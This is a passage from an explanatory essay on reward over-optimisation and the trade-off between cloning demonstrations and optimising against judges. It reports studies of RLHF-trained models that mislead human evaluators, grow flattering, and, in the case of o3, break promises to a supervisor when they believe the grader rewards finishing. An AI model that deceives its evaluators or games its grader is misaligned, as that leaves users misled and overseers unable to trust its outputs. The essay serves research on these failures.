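R is the improvement in the gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives the largest improvement at d = 2 and no improvement at d = 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 148 outputs and the return to zero at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

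Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping training early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

Simple random error does not explain why quality falls. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so average quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. The fall must come from errors that don't fit this pattern, such as errors that grow as outputs become more unusual.

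In this experiment the gold model was right by definition, so all the errors came from the smaller models' failure to learn its standard. Human judges make mistakes, and a reward model that learned their standard perfectly would learn those mistakes too.

### Whether training teaches models to mislead people

A policy that exploits only the reward model's errors may produce outputs that any person would reject. Bad outputs that people also accept are more worrying. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

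After preference training, people approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were barely more accurate. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions | Verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
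| Passage questions | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Models misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded them for being correct, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

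A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on these figures. They report major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but the table cannot show how large the effect is in a properly built pipeline.

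Other evidence supports the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

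### Missing information, shared beliefs and style

The right remedy depends on why the judge is wrong. Some judges lack information. A reader with three minutes for a long passage cannot check every quotation, and the judge in the junction example cannot see the cyclist. More time, another camera or a good assistant can help these judges. Information that the policy chooses may not help, because WebGPT could learn to quote whatever sources its judges found persuasive.

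Other judges share the demonstrators' false beliefs or habits. Suppose the judges also think rolling stops are fine, and prefer a clip with a rolling stop 73% of the time. The drivers and the clone both roll through 85% of the time. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the car's rate rises to 94% with a penalty of λ = 1, and to 98% with a weaker penalty of λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the car stops at about one junction in 125,000. Giving these judges a clearer view of the junction would not help, because they already see the rolling stop and approve of it.

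Judges can also respond to style instead of substance. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising against models of those preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. A bias toward a style is especially easy to exploit because a policy can make almost any answer longer, more confident or more flattering, whereas it can exploit a judge's false belief about medicine only when the question is medical.

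Some verdicts may not express a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that annotators' inconsistencies in two datasets leaned in particular directions rather than being random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Such annotators can therefore change what a reward model learns, because their inconsistencies need not cancel out even when there are many of them.

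### Models that side with their grader

A capable language model may learn not just one judge's blind spots but a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

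To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on either preference.

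The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Each copy faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
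| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers as training went on. Its choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

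They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests during another group's training. On one style choice, swapping the grader's preference changed the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Safety-trained models might also behave differently. But the results suggest that correcting a judge may not be enough. If a developer starts penalising broken promises, a reward-seeking model may learn only that this grader now checks for them, and still break promises when it believes nobody is checking. Behaviour cloning does not create this pressure to learn what a grader checks.

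### Wrong preference labels in robot training

Robots can also learn from comparisons, some of which will be labeled wrongly. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) began with cloned policies that could do a task in several ways, such as passing obstacles on the left or the right. They used preference labels to steer each policy toward one of these ways, and reversed some of the labels at random to imitate mistakes.

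Ordinary preference training tries to satisfy every label. If one of three labels is wrong, a policy that satisfies all three cannot be the one the person wanted. RoDiF looks for a policy that satisfies at least a fraction 1 − γ of the labels, where γ is a cautious estimate of the fraction that are wrong. If γ is one third, the policy needs to satisfy only two of the three labels.

The table shows how often the robot did the task in the preferred way.

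| Task | Before preference training | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Push blocks to targets | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sort blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Align a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stack blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

On the obstacle task with 20% of labels reversed, the best of three competing methods took the preferred route 70% of the time and the worst 9%. RoDiF therefore tolerated many wrong labels, although it worked less well on sorting and stacking even when every label was right. For the first two tasks, Vatsa and colleagues chose γ using the share of labels they had reversed. A developer would have to estimate that share.

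These were random errors. If most judges preferred the wrong route, the method would treat the correct minority as mistaken. Even so, RoDiF allows for wrong labels, whereas Recap marks every human correction as positive.

### Helping judges and limiting their influence

One way to help a judge who misses faults is to have another model look for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to read a question and an answer and list problems in the answer. For most of the training data, contractors hid bugs in code and recorded what they had done. They then rated critiques of that code, already knowing at least one fault that a good critique should find.

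CriticGPT found substantially more of the hidden bugs in the code than experienced contractors did. The researchers also ran a version of it on ChatGPT training data that a human annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The gap is partly due to selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

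Because CriticGPT needs only a question and an answer, developers could also use it to check demonstrations written by people. But it sometimes invented bugs, and critiques that found more real bugs tended to include more false ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer false bugs than the model alone. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether better ratings led to better models, and they warn that critics could introduce new consistent biases. Since CriticGPT learned from human ratings, it may have learned which criticisms people find convincing as well as which are correct.

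Written grading criteria, or rubrics, help make graders less swayed by style. A grader who must check whether an answer recommends urgent care has less room to reward a confident tone. But a model trained against a rubric can neglect anything the rubric leaves out. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages, which its training rules did not penalise.

Using several judges helps when their mistakes differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting points. They scored each answer by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, both methods prevented over-optimisation for up to 12,500 outputs, even after the researchers had mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. The plain average did not prevent it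 with the mislabelled data.

With reinforcement learning, the cautious scores also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality. But all five reward models learned from the same labels, so a consistent mistake in the labels would probably appear in all five without making them disagree. *IR³* (2026) proposes identifying the features of a reward that a policy exploits and penalising them directly, though someone still has to decide which features count as exploits.

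Developers can also optimise less. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the score keeps rising after quality has peaked. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of data. In their model, the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence from the original policy. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by about 2.3, enough for best-of-n to draw about ten times as many outputs safely. The benefit grows much more slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the improvement possible with 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

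Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula fitted the results well, even when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. The team has not yet tested it with human preferences, and it cannot protect against a judge who is consistently wrong.

### Biases of machine judges

Developers can have a model check far more work than people could, but models are biased judges too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on November 17, 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who used such a model to choose between human demonstrations and the model's own answers could discard the better demonstrations. Training on the rest would then move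 the policy further toward what the judge prefers.

A judge and a policy built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is right. Checking a sample of answers against something neither model produced, such as a test result, can reveal a shared mistake that a second copy of the same model would usually miss.

### When a demonstrator's mistakes cost less

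In the junction example, drawing four plans and letting the judge pick one removes about 37 clumsy plans per 100 trips but adds about three dangerous ones. This is better than copying only if a dangerous plan is less than about 13 times as bad as a clumsy one. With 16 plans, the limit falls to about three times. With 100 plans, copying is better even if a dangerous plan is only two thirds as bad as a clumsy one. A near miss with a cyclist is surely more than 13 times as bad as a clumsy turn, so the firm should prefer the clone even to selection from four plans.

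Copying is therefore safer when demonstrators rarely make serious mistakes, judges cannot see some of the most harmful ones, and the developer plans to optimise hard. It is also safer when judges share the demonstrators' habits, because optimisation can turn a common mistake into an almost universal one. Judging is better when demonstrators often make mistakes that are easy to see and that judges recognise as mistakes.

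The firm may need different remedies for different mistakes. Graders who know and apply the traffic code can recognise a rolling stop in any clip that shows the line, so their verdicts should lead to full stops more often than the drivers' 15%. But they cannot penalise a near miss that the camera doesn't capture. To prevent such near misses, the firm needs another camera or a sensor that measures the distance to cyclists. Until it has one, it should keep the car's behaviour close to that of careful drivers.
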